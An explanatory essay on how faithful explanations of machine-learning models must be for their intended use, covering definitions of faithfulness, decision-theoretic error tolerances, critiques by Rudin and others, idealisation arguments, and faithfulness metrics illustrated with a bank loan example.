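# How faithful an AI explanation must be for the use it serves

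## What a faithful explanation is, and why its use matters

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system gave a particular output or how it works in general. It may be a short list of the inputs that mattered most, or a many-page description of the internal computation. People need explanations because most current systems are built with machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers (the model) to fit past data, and no one writes down the rules the finished model follows. The field that tries to provide these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

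An explanation is faithful when it describes the model correctly. Researchers mostly agree that faithfulness is valuable but disagree about how faithful an explanation needs to be. One proposal is that this depends on the intended use, meaning the decision or task the explanation should inform and the person who has to make that decision or perform that task.

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a machine-learning model and turns one applicant down because of his score. Four people want an explanation. The bank's engineer suspects a fault and wants to find the input or part of the model that produced the low score so she can repair it. The applicant wants to know what to change before he applies again. An outside auditor cares less about this refusal than about whether the model treats some groups worse than others over thousands of decisions, and she has to consider that the bank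 may prefer a flattering answer. An economist who studies why people default hopes the model has picked up a pattern nobody had noticed.

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that he would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. If that is true, he has more or less what he wanted. The engineer has learned very little, since the statement stays true even if the £30,000 was a typing error on the form. The auditor cannot infer anything about groups from a single case. The economist has the hardest problem, because her question is about borrowers and the explanation is about a model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) illustrates her difficulty with two models that score the same on reliability and on faithfulness, although only one of them has learned the real structure of the phenomenon. Neither measure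 takes that structure as an input, so no weighting of the two can pick out the right model. Knowledge of the structure has to come from elsewhere, for instance from the choice of training data or from independent theory.

### Faithful to what, and convincing to whom

The usual definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language-processing models. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. For example, a developer can train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a model. The generator will then produce the sort of reasons that people give, whether or not those reasons had anything to do with the model's output. Jacovi and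 Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

"Reasoning process" can mean several things. On one reading, called behavioural faithfulness, an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the outputs change when the inputs change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases a test on a version of this idea. An observer sees a model's answer to a question, with or without the explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions better.

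The more demanding reading, mechanistic faithfulness, requires the explanation to correctly describe the internal computation that produces the outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this "explanatory faithfulness" and define it layer by layer. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a set of intermediate values called activations. The definition treats the explanation as an algorithm that predicts these activations as well as the outputs. The explanation is faithful, over a given range of data, to the extent that its predicted values *s*ᵢ at each layer *i* closely match the model's actual activations *x*ᵢ. An algorithm that reaches the same outputs by different steps does not meet this definition.

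Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the available data, an explanation could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", yet give a false account of the computation. Changing only the race on a file would expose the error, because the model's prediction would stay the same, so even behavioural faithfulness depends on which inputs one compares. For the auditor at the bank, this kind of error is among the most serious an explanation can contain.

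### The forms an explanation can take

A feature attribution scores each input by its influence on the output. For a loan application, it might give scores to the applicant's debt and income, and a smaller one to his years at the same address. LIME and SHAP are two common methods. LIME gets its scores by fitting a simple model, such as a linear function, to the complicated model's behaviour near a single case. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 70.6% had used feature attribution, using 16 different techniques between them.

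A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change, as in the bank's sentence about £45,000. It covers only inputs and outputs, not the model's internal workings. If a person can make the changes it describes, the explanation may also offer recourse, meaning steps that turn a refusal into an acceptance.

Circuits and sparse autoencoders belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A circuit is a set of internal components that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. To support the claim, researchers typically disable or alter the components and check whether the behaviour changes as expected.

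A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each meant to stand for one concept. Researchers then label the features, often by looking at the inputs that activate them, and a label can be half right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses this problem for a related tool, which describes an internal state in a sentence and is tested by how well a second program can rebuild the state from that sentence. In a hypothetical example, the sentence gives the kind of word that activates the state, such as "sorry", and also claims that the state is a decision by the model to break bad news gently. The second program may need only the kind of word to rebuild the state, so the claim about a decision could be false without lowering the score.

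A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. It reads like an explanation, and it is the easiest kind to make plausible because these models write so fluently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how explanations in general can be coherent and persuasive but still miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output.

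### How the use came to set the standard

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) began by asking when people need explanations. Postal-code sorting works without them, either because mistakes do little harm or because people have come to trust the system through long use. They argued that explanations are needed when a system's builders could not fully specify what they wanted from it. For example, a bank may want a fair model for loan approval but be unable to define fairness in a form that a computer can optimise.

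Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close each comes to the real use. An application-grounded evaluation measures how well real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the help of an explanation. A human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. For example, lay participants might get an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few terms an explanation contains. It costs little, but Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to use it mainly where human experiments had already validated the stand-in. They also hypothesized about what makes two tasks need similar explanations. The factors they listed included the user's time and expertise, and whether the user wants the reason for one decision, such as a rejected loan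 application, or the pattern across all decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg insisted on distinguishing an explanation's faithfulness from its users' success at a task. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one, and that user performance does not measure it either. They were much less strict about how faithful an explanation must be. Every explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means that it will deviate from what the model does on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked the field for criteria that would allow a researcher to call a method "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice".

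They suggested two ways of grading faithfulness. A method might be faithful enough for some models and tasks but not others, such as for judging whether film reviews are favourable but not for answering questions. Or it might be faithful only in some regions of the input space. For example, it might be reliable for salaried loan applicants but not for self-employed ones. They left the formal criteria for other researchers to work out. In this scheme, the use matters only for deciding how much faithfulness is enough, not for defining or measuring it.

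In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied whether people's requirements for an explanation vary with its use. They asked 35 XAI experts, and 32 crowd workers with experience of investing, to imagine tasks such as auditing a model or using it to help make a decision, and to rate the importance of twelve criteria on a five-point scale. In the combined ratings, faithfulness scored 4.66 for auditing. It scored 4.10 for capability assessment, where a user is learning what a system can and cannot do, and ranked fourth, behind being easy to understand, conveying the model's uncertainty and being open about the explanation's own limits. One participant thought that "some omission on details may be beneficial for first-comers". The experts' ratings varied significantly with the task, but not significantly with the application, which was loans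 for some experts and medical diagnosis or hiring for others.

This is decent evidence that priorities change with the use, but it comes from a small sample giving opinions about imagined tasks, and nobody measured whether the explanations people said they wanted would have helped them. Faithfulness also had the highest average of all twelve criteria, 4.31, and stayed above 4 even in the context where it scored lowest, so the same figures could also support the view that every use requires faithfulness.

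Buchholz (2022) gives the philosophical version of the proposal in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. He borrows a principle of instrumental rationality, that given an end, one ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further that end. The end of an explanation has a topic (what it should explain), a stakeholder (to whom) and a goal (why); the means is the instrument, such as LIME or a counterfactual. A detailed account of the model's internal processes is the wrong instrument for a loan applicant with no technical training who asks about the decision. But knowing who is asking is not enough to choose the instrument. Buchholz imagines a second applicant, curious about machine learning, who needs two different explanations, one of why the bank decided as it did and another of how the system works inside.

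Nobody can therefore say whether a method is suitable until someone has stated the explanation's purpose in enough detail, and Buchholz complains that the European Union's data protection regulation and its draft AI Act require transparency without doing so. The topic, stakeholder and goal in his own scheme narrow down the kind of explanation, but they do not set a tolerance, that is, how often and in what way the explanation may be wrong before it stops serving its use. Guo, Ustun and Hullman use decision theory to set one.

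### Two positions against it

Rudin thinks that searching for a sufficient degree of faithfulness is a mistake for high-stakes decisions. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model built to imitate most of what an opaque model does. She argues that if the second model were completely faithful, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. So explanations of this kind must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no reason to trust the explanation or the original model.

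Her alternative is a model that people can read directly, so that it serves as its own explanation. She rejects the common belief that such models predict less well, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. Three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. She therefore suggests a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation may deploy an opaque model where an interpretable one performs equally well. She thinks this might be feasible in credit scoring, among other fields. The bank's engineer, the applicant and the auditor would then all read the same short scorecard, and there would be hardly any need to ask how faithful it is.

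The case is strong where such a scorecard exists, but weaker where nobody knows how to build one. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that separate explanations are often the only tools available for large language models. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. Researchers had made it about attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words over others, before later work cast doubt on it. The argument that explanations must be wrong is also narrower than it first appears, because it applies to a second model that imitates the first on all inputs. The bank's sentence about £45,000 doesn't try to imitate the model, and it can be exactly true of one application while leaving almost everything out. Rudin has separate objections to counterfactuals, including that the smallest change that would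 reverse a decision may differ from one person to the next.

The opposite position is that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be useful, and that usefulness is what should count. The second half of this is hard to dispute. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, observe that an explanation can be correct and of no use for the task at hand, and the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* makes the same complaint about research that offers guarantees of faithfulness with no particular task in view. The habit seems widespread. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024; 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a study with users. (Those tests do not even measure one thing,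 since two faithfulness metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.)

The more contentious half of the claim is that faithfulness is unnecessary. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) contrasts a doctor, who needs a faithful explanation to make a diagnosis, with a student, who needs a plausible one to learn from. But the student presumably wants to understand a subject such as algebra, and an explanation of algebra can be excellent without explaining the model at all. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) hold that an explanation has to be faithful when someone treats it as evidence about why the model behaved as it did. They include the notices that American lenders must send to refused applicants among such cases.

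A better example for those who judge explanations by their usefulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, who offered it as a warning. They imagine a system that answers questions and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong, so the highlights never reflect what the model did. Users still do better with them, because a sensible-looking highlight goes with a correct answer. This explanation works for someone who only has to decide whether to accept the answer, and making it faithful might well make it less helpful. But an engineer who used the same highlights to correct the model's reliance on those words would be wasting effort, because the words were picked at random.

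## Stating the use as a decision and setting the tolerable error

The random highlights help one reader and mislead another because the two use them differently. So one has to write down what the reader will do with an explanation before asking how faithful it must be. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) do this in *Explanations are a Means to an End* using statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well when some relevant fact is unknown.

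### The parts of a decision

Their description starts with the states, the facts that might hold. Exactly one state holds, but the decision-maker doesn't know which. The actions are what she can do, and the utility is a number for how good the result of each action would be in each state. The prior is the probability of each state before she learns anything about the case. Whatever she learns after that is a signal. By default, the signals are the details of the case, the model's prediction, and the explanation.

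Guo and colleagues think any use fits this form if there is a true state that the person is uncertain about when she acts. In their debugging example, the action is the repaired model a developer produces, and the utility is its accuracy on new data. In their auditing example, the action is to name the bias the training data introduced, and the utility is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other.

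The main example is a doctor deciding whether to perform an invasive biopsy. If she performs it, the utility is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. If she does not, the utility is 0.5 either way, since nobody finds out whether the disease was there. The expected utility of the biopsy therefore equals the probability of disease, and she should perform it when that probability is above 0.5.

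Suppose 40 of every 100 patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else scores 0.4 on average if she operates on everyone and 0.5 if she operates on no one. Guo and colleagues call the better of these scores, 0.5, the baseline. Now suppose that X-rays divide the patients into two equal groups, and that 70% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease. If she operates only on the first group, her average rises to (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. This is the benchmark, the best score anyone could get with that information. The X-rays are worth the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, 0.1.

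Those patients are invented. When Guo and colleagues estimated the same quantities from MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR, two datasets of hospital records and chest X-rays, the difference was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. They concluded that explanations had some room to help. But the figure depends heavily on the set-up. They chose the utility of 0.5 for demonstration and inferred from blood tests which patients had the disease, a heart condition.

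### Three values of an explanation

They call the gap between benchmark and baseline the theoretic value of explanation, although no explanation enters the calculation. They see this as an advantage because it lets a researcher rule out a hopeless task before building anything. If knowing everything about each patient would barely improve the doctor's decisions, an explanation of a prediction about that patient won't improve them much either.

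The human-complementary value accounts for what people already know. The researcher collects the decisions people make without the explanation, gives those decisions to an ideal reasoner, and calculates how much better the reasoner would do with the full details of each case. In the biopsy example this also came to about 0.12, which suggests that the decisions had used little of the available information. However, Guo and colleagues simulated the decisions by applying fixed rules to radiologists' reports, so the result applies to those rules and not to decisions made by doctors.

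The behavioural value is how much the explanation changes real people's average score, and researchers usually measure it with a randomised experiment. It can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who ignores the case and follows the prior. Guo and colleagues take that as a sign of a badly designed task, since simply telling people the prior might have helped.

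The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* recommends checking the first two values before giving anyone the explanation, then using them to interpret the third. An improvement of 0.01 is poor if 0.12 was possible, but good if the maximum possible was 0.015. Guo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to existing user studies.

They also compared four explanations of the biopsy model's predictions. Two were the attribution methods LIME and SHAP, and the other two each showed the doctor a similar patient, one with the same prediction and one with a different prediction. The similar patients gave more information about the disease than the attribution scores did, but all four explanations gave far less than the case details, so a doctor would still have to get most of what she needed from the patient's record.

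### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the case details and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. Software computes the explanation from those details and the prediction, so the explanation cannot add information about the disease. In their notation, *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*), where *R* is the best achievable score, *X* the case details, *Ŷ* the prediction and *Z* the explanation. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all the inputs the model used.

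An ideal reasoner in this sense knows how often each state occurs with every combination of signals, and always picks the best action. Real people fall short of this. A doctor may miss a faint shadow on an X-ray, or see everything but choose badly because she is in a hurry. An explanation can help with either problem, but how much it helps depends partly on the person. An explanation that helps a trainee may not help a specialist who would have spotted the shadow anyway.

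None of these formulas contains a term for faithfulness, so an unfaithful explanation has positive behavioural value if it leads people to better decisions, and a perfectly faithful one has none if nobody can use it. Guo and colleagues accept this and hold that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding.

But faithfulness matters again when the unknown state is a fact about the model. Unlike the doctor, who is asking about a patient, the bank's engineer and the refused applicant are asking about a model. An explanation that misdescribes the model on the point they ask about gives them the wrong answer.

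The proof is also less relevant to the engineer, because it assumes that the explanation can be computed from the case and the prediction alone. Two models can give the same application the same score through different internal steps. She could learn which model she has from a description of those steps, but even an ideal reasoner could not work it out from the application and the score.

### What is hard to write down

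Listing the actions is harder than it looks. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about imagined AI systems, one recommending drug doses and the other placing students in courses. The participants described 60 different actions that relied on 12 kinds of information. Some, such as phoning the pharmacist, took place away from the screen, and others were changes in thinking. One doctor, asked how they would use information about the model's variables, answered "I think I would trust the application more", and admitted that this was hardly an action.

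Trust has no utility in the framework until someone specifies what the doctor would do differently because of it. A partial solution is to ask her for a probability, for example that the recommended dose is right, and score her answer with a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by reporting what they believe. Guo and colleagues show that any decision problem can be translated into this form.

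People can also disagree about the utilities. For example, how much doctors mind missing a disease depends on the patient's age. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every threshold at which a person might switch from one action to the other, and reporting the worst result.

This does not help if the score leaves out something the person cares about. A reader of the blog post imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student not to study physics, because she will probably regret it, and explains that the department mistreats women. The student might enrol out of indignation, which would lower her score, and still be glad to have the explanation. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the decision problem is wrongly specified.

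### From a threshold to a tolerance

The doctor should operate when the probability of disease passes a threshold. The same reasoning can give a threshold for acting on an explanation, and from that a tolerance for its errors. The formulas and numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Guo and colleagues.

Take a single claim from an explanation, such as "this component causes the low scores". Let *r* be the chance that the claim is right, *B* the gain from acting on it if it is right, and *C* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. Someone who acts without checking can expect *rB* − (1 − *r*)*C*. This is positive when

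*r* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

The biopsy fits the formula. Compared with not operating, operating gains the doctor 0.5 if the patient has the disease and loses 0.5 if not, so *r* must be above 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 50%.

A person who can check the claim first is in a different position. She pays the cost of checking, *V*, every time, but acts only on claims that turn out to be right. If the check is reliable she can expect *rB* − *V*, which is positive when

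*r* > *V*/*B*.

A claim treated this way is a lead. Suppose that finding the fault would save the engineer 20 hours and checking a component takes her one hour. Then *V*/*B* is 1/20, and the leads are worth following if more than 5% of them are right. Even if 18 out of 19 leads point to the wrong component, she spends 19 hours checking and saves 20.

Now suppose that the bank's software sends advice to refused applicants without anyone looking at it. Good advice gains an applicant 1 unit. Bad advice loses him 99 units, perhaps because he sells his car to clear a debt that had nothing to do with the refusal. Here *C*/(*B* + *C*) is 99/100, so the advice has to be right more than 99% of the time. If the bank could instead test each piece of advice by running the altered application through the model, at a cost of 0.5 units, and send only what passed, the advice would have to be right only more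 than 50% of the time. Testing would be better than sending the advice unchecked unless more than about 99.5% of it was already right.

The threshold depends heavily on how good the check is. Suppose the engineer's check confirms one in ten of the false claims she tests, and each unnecessary repair that follows wastes 100 hours. If *f* is the share of false claims that pass the check and *C* is the time wasted on each unnecessary repair, the condition becomes *r* > (*V* + *fC*)/(*B* + *fC*). With her numbers, the threshold rises from 5% to 11/30, or about 37%.

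It is also easy to use the wrong number for *r*. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 components, 20 of which are faulty. It flags 18 of the faulty ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones. The tool is right about 949 components, or roughly 95%, but only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, point to real faults. An engineer with a reliable check can still benefit from those flags. With the bad check, she would lose time by following them, despite the tool's high overall accuracy.

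### Faults that nobody found

The formulas cover only the claims that somebody makes. In the last example the tool missed two faulty components, so the sum omits them. An engineer who wants to improve the model may not care, since she has 18 faults to repair. Her manager, who has to certify that the model is safe to use, should care a lot. Although any one component that the tool passed has a 99.8% chance of being sound (931 out of 933), the statement "no faults remain" is false.

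Showing that an AI model has a fault takes different evidence from showing that it has none. An auditor can establish that a fault is present by finding it and demonstrating what it does, even if the explanation that suggested where to look was poor. To conclude that there are no faults, the auditor needs an upper limit on how many the method misses, and successful finds alone don't provide one, however many there are.

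One way to get a limit on the share of faults the method misses is to plant faults and count how many it finds. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if it finds all of *n* independently planted faults, one can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3/*n* of such faults. Finding all of 60 planted faults would support a limit of 5%, and finding all of 300 would support 1%. Both limits apply only to faults like the planted ones. A fault that arose in training, or that someone hid on purpose, may be much harder to find.

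The limit greatly affects what a clean result means. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and an inspector's method never raises false alarms. If the method misses half of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault only to about 11%. If it misses 5% of them, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.2%. The inspector needs at least a rough estimate of the miss rate to know how much a clean result lowers the chance of a fault.

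For large neural networks, there is usually no such limit. A regulator might want credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes using interpretability to support such claims as a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose internal values anyone can inspect.

### When the measured reliability stops applying

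A value of *r* comes from a test on particular cases, and it may be wrong for the case at hand in at least three situations.

An explanation method can be accurate overall and still fail on unusual inputs. It could be right about 99% of 10,000 loan applications and wrong about all 100 from recent immigrants. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness by region of the input space, which would catch this if someone thought to treat recent immigrants as a region. The harm from errors can also differ between groups. If recent immigrants have fewer other lenders, bad advice harms them more, and the explanations they receive need to meet a higher threshold.

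The formulas also treat errors as accidents, but a bank that wants to mislead people with a flattering answer can choose which errors to make. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses "explanation hacking", in which someone exploits a flexible method to show people only the explanations they will find agreeable. She also cites experiments in which researchers made LIME and SHAP hide the feature that mattered most to a model. A reliability of 99% measured on untampered models does not protect against this. The outside auditor would have to measure *r* while someone tries to fool her, or choose the cases and run the explanation method herself.

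The last is reuse. Researchers have proposed counterfactual explanations for three purposes: to explain a decision, to give people grounds to contest it, and to tell them how to reverse it. Sullivan warns that the standard may rise considerably when one explanation has to serve several purposes at once. The bank's sentence about £45,000 may be good advice on how to get the loan. If the applicant's lawyer later presents it as the reason for the refusal, that is a different claim and may be false, because paying off a debt might also have reversed the decision. Testing the sentence as advice therefore doesn't give a value of *r* for its use as a reason.

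### Can a false explanation give real understanding?

All this assumes that it can be sensible to rely on a partly false explanation, which many critics doubt. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls their argument the rationalisation objection. Because LIME's second model works differently from the original and sometimes disagrees with it, the critics infer that it offers only a rationalisation, an invented story about the original. They also infer that people who believe the story get what Babic and colleagues named "ersatz understanding". Rudin makes a similar argument, that such explanations must be wrong in some cases.

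Fleisher admits that the second model works differently and that its match is imperfect. But he argues that it can still give significant understanding, since the same objection would apply to much of science. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. It belongs to a theory that treats molecules as though they never interact, although they do, yet learning the law still helps a student understand gases. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by using a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction, and this also seems to improve understanding.

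Philosophers call deliberate falsehoods of this kind idealisations. Fleisher lists three benefits that help to distinguish them from mistakes: they make a model simple enough to grasp, show what makes no difference to the result, and let people concentrate on one causal pattern among many. He argues that LIME can have all three. Its linear model misrepresents a neural network, but it may correctly identify the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a factor in the result.

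The comparison shows that a partly false explanation can be useful, but not that any particular LIME explanation is good. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, such as at high pressure, and have other equations for those conditions, but a loan officer looking at a LIME chart has no such knowledge. One can also argue that the false parts of an idealisation are merely convenient and that all the understanding comes from the true parts. If so, calling LIME an idealisation still leaves open which parts of its output are true.

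Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, and asks how to distinguish a successful idealisation from a deceptive one. Her example of a failure is a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. People were using the model to find out who was responsible for the pollution, and the assumption distorted the answer.

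She borrows the philosopher Michael Strevens's standard that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She then considers three ways to test for this. The first requires the explanation model to give the same output as the original on every input. The second removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and requires the original's decision to stay the same. The third relaxes either requirement so that it must hold only with a probability above some threshold *t*. LIME and SHAP fail the strict version of the first test, since the best method in one comparison agreed with the original about 85% of the time.

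Sullivan thinks that whether the relaxed version is good enough depends on the purpose. It could be appropriate for debugging or for removing bias from a model, but it may not suit someone who wants to know the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one. She suspects that even a *t* of 0.8 is too low for a claim about causes, but gives no method for choosing *t*. The formulas above are one possible method, and they would set *t* at 0.05 for the engineer with a quick and reliable check.

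Sullivan argues that counterfactual explanations also involve a judgement about which differences matter, because somebody has to pick a few from a large number of true ones. This applies even if, as their supporters say, the explanations cannot be false because the software generates them from the model itself.

### Tolerance as an excuse

"Good enough for the purpose" could become an excuse. A company with a cheap, inaccurate explanation method could call its errors idealisations and then look for a purpose that tolerates them. Fleisher sets a limit on such errors. He thinks that if a bank tells an applicant his income was too low, his low income must have driven the decision, or the bank has failed to respect his right to an explanation. The bank owes this to the applicant, so the requirement would hold even if the gains from a less accurate explanation outweighed the losses.

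Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, go further and reject a sliding scale of fidelity. They argue that an explanation may leave things out, and may describe the model more coarsely if it preserves what matters to the decision and signals the approximation, but it may never give a reason that the model does not support. Higher stakes allow fewer omissions and require stricter checking, but the duty not to misrepresent is the same for a classroom exercise as for a clinical decision. This position is conceptual. Their fieldwork, interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, could show what people want from explanations but not what happens when explanations are wrong.

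Their rule seems to forbid the engineer's leads, most of which are false. Much of this conflict goes away if the tool makes a more modest claim, such as "Component 14 is worth an hour's check, and about one such suggestion in ten is right". That can be true even though component 14 probably doesn't cause the error, and it is all she needs. But people drop qualifications when they pass information on, and the suggestion may well appear in her manager's slides as "Component 14 causes the error". The tolerance therefore has to account for who else will read the explanation.

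Meske and colleagues' rule does not specify who chooses *B* and *C*, and this choice is the most likely source of the excuse. If the bank calculates the threshold for its own advice, it may count its own losses from bad advice, such as a few complaints, and leave out the applicant's car. The threshold could then fall from 99% to almost any lower value. So the people who bear the losses, or someone acting for them, should have a say in the numbers, and everyone should agree on them before the test. Otherwise it will be very tempting to set the tolerance at whatever error the method achieved.

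### A checklist for stating the use

Orgad and colleagues offer a practical version of these steps for researchers who study the insides of neural networks. They advise the researcher to name the problem she hopes to solve and the audience who could act on her findings, and to propose a concrete action. She should then validate the proposal, ideally by taking the action herself and showing its effect. They also recommend testing on realistic models and data, and judging success by practical measures, including whether the method beats simpler alternatives such as rewording the model's instructions or training it further.

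They define an "action" as a decision that people would not have made without the finding, and whose aim lies outside interpretability research. Using a newly discovered circuit to find more circuits would not count. The form of the finding should depend on its audience. An engineer debugging an application needs explanations of its errors, while an auditor enforcing a rule needs a summary of the whole system. They grade work on how precisely it specifies the action and how much evidence there is that the action helps. Even among papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% had at least one reviewer who thought them insufficiently actionable.

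They want explanations to be faithful as well as useful. For work that changes a model's behaviour, one of their criteria is that interfering with the components an explanation identifies should produce the predicted change and leave unrelated behaviour alone. They also do not think all research must have an immediate use. They cite the computer scientist David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will matter, and say they do not disagree.

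The checklist has no step for the tolerable error, which would fit naturally between the action and its validation. The engineer at the bank might complete the list as follows. The goal is to stop the model from giving wrongly low scores, she is the audience, and the action is to inspect the components that the explanation names. A reliable check of each suggestion takes an hour and a correct suggestion saves 20 hours, so more than one suggestion in twenty must be right. To validate the method, she follows its suggestions on faults whose location she already knows, and compares the time this takes with the time trial and error would take.

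## Choosing what the explanation must be faithful to

The engineer can only count how many suggestions are right if she knows what would make one right. For many explanations this is unclear. Suppose the bank's software marks "missed payment" as the important entry on a refused application. This could mean that a missed payment alone is enough to produce a high risk score, that the score would have been much lower without it, or that it added more to the score than anything else. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

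Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must describe the model's behaviour accurately, but someone still has to decide what the explanation claims, which inputs it covers and how strictly it must hold.

### How two faithfulness metrics can disagree

Researchers have written many formulas for faithfulness, and each fills in the missing claim in its own way. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two of them in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that mark the passages behind their answers. Let *s*(*x*) be the score a model gives to its chosen output on the input *x*, such as the risk score that led the bank to refuse a loan. Let *x*₊ be the same input with only the marked features kept, and *x*₋ the input with the marked features removed. Then

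sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*₊)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*₋)

A low sufficiency figure is good because it means the marked features nearly reproduce the score on their own. Comprehensiveness should be high, which means the score falls a long way when those features are removed. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim these were the best possible metrics, and they called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

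A third metric, infidelity, applies to feature attributions:

infidelity = E[(*φ* · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²]

*φ* is the list of attribution scores, *I* is a random change subtracted from the input, and E is the average over many such changes. The product *φ* · *I* multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and sums the results to predict the fall in the model's score. The expression in square brackets is the actual fall. An infidelity of zero means every prediction was exact.

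Suppose an applicant has three marks against him: a missed payment, a low income and a high debt. Removing a mark means replacing it with an ordinary value for an approved applicant. The bank's model gives the following illustrative scores.

| Marks left in the application | Risk score |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 |
| Low income and high debt | 0.80 |
| Missed payment and high debt | 0.60 |
| Missed payment and low income | 0.60 |
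| Missed payment only | 0.50 |
| Low income only | 0.20 |
| High debt only | 0.20 |
| None | 0.05 |

One explanation names the missed payment and another names the low income. For the missed payment, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. For the low income, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A more faithful explanation has lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness, so the missed payment is more faithful by the first measure and the low income by the second.

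Both calculations are correct. A missed payment raises the score a lot by itself, whereas a low income matters mainly in combination with a high debt. If the bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.65, the applicant could get the loan by raising his income to an ordinary level (a score of 0.60) but not by getting the missed payment off his record (a score of 0.80). Comprehensiveness therefore identifies the more useful explanation for him. A credit officer who wants to know how much a missed payment raises the score of an otherwise ordinary application needs the comparison that sufficiency uses.

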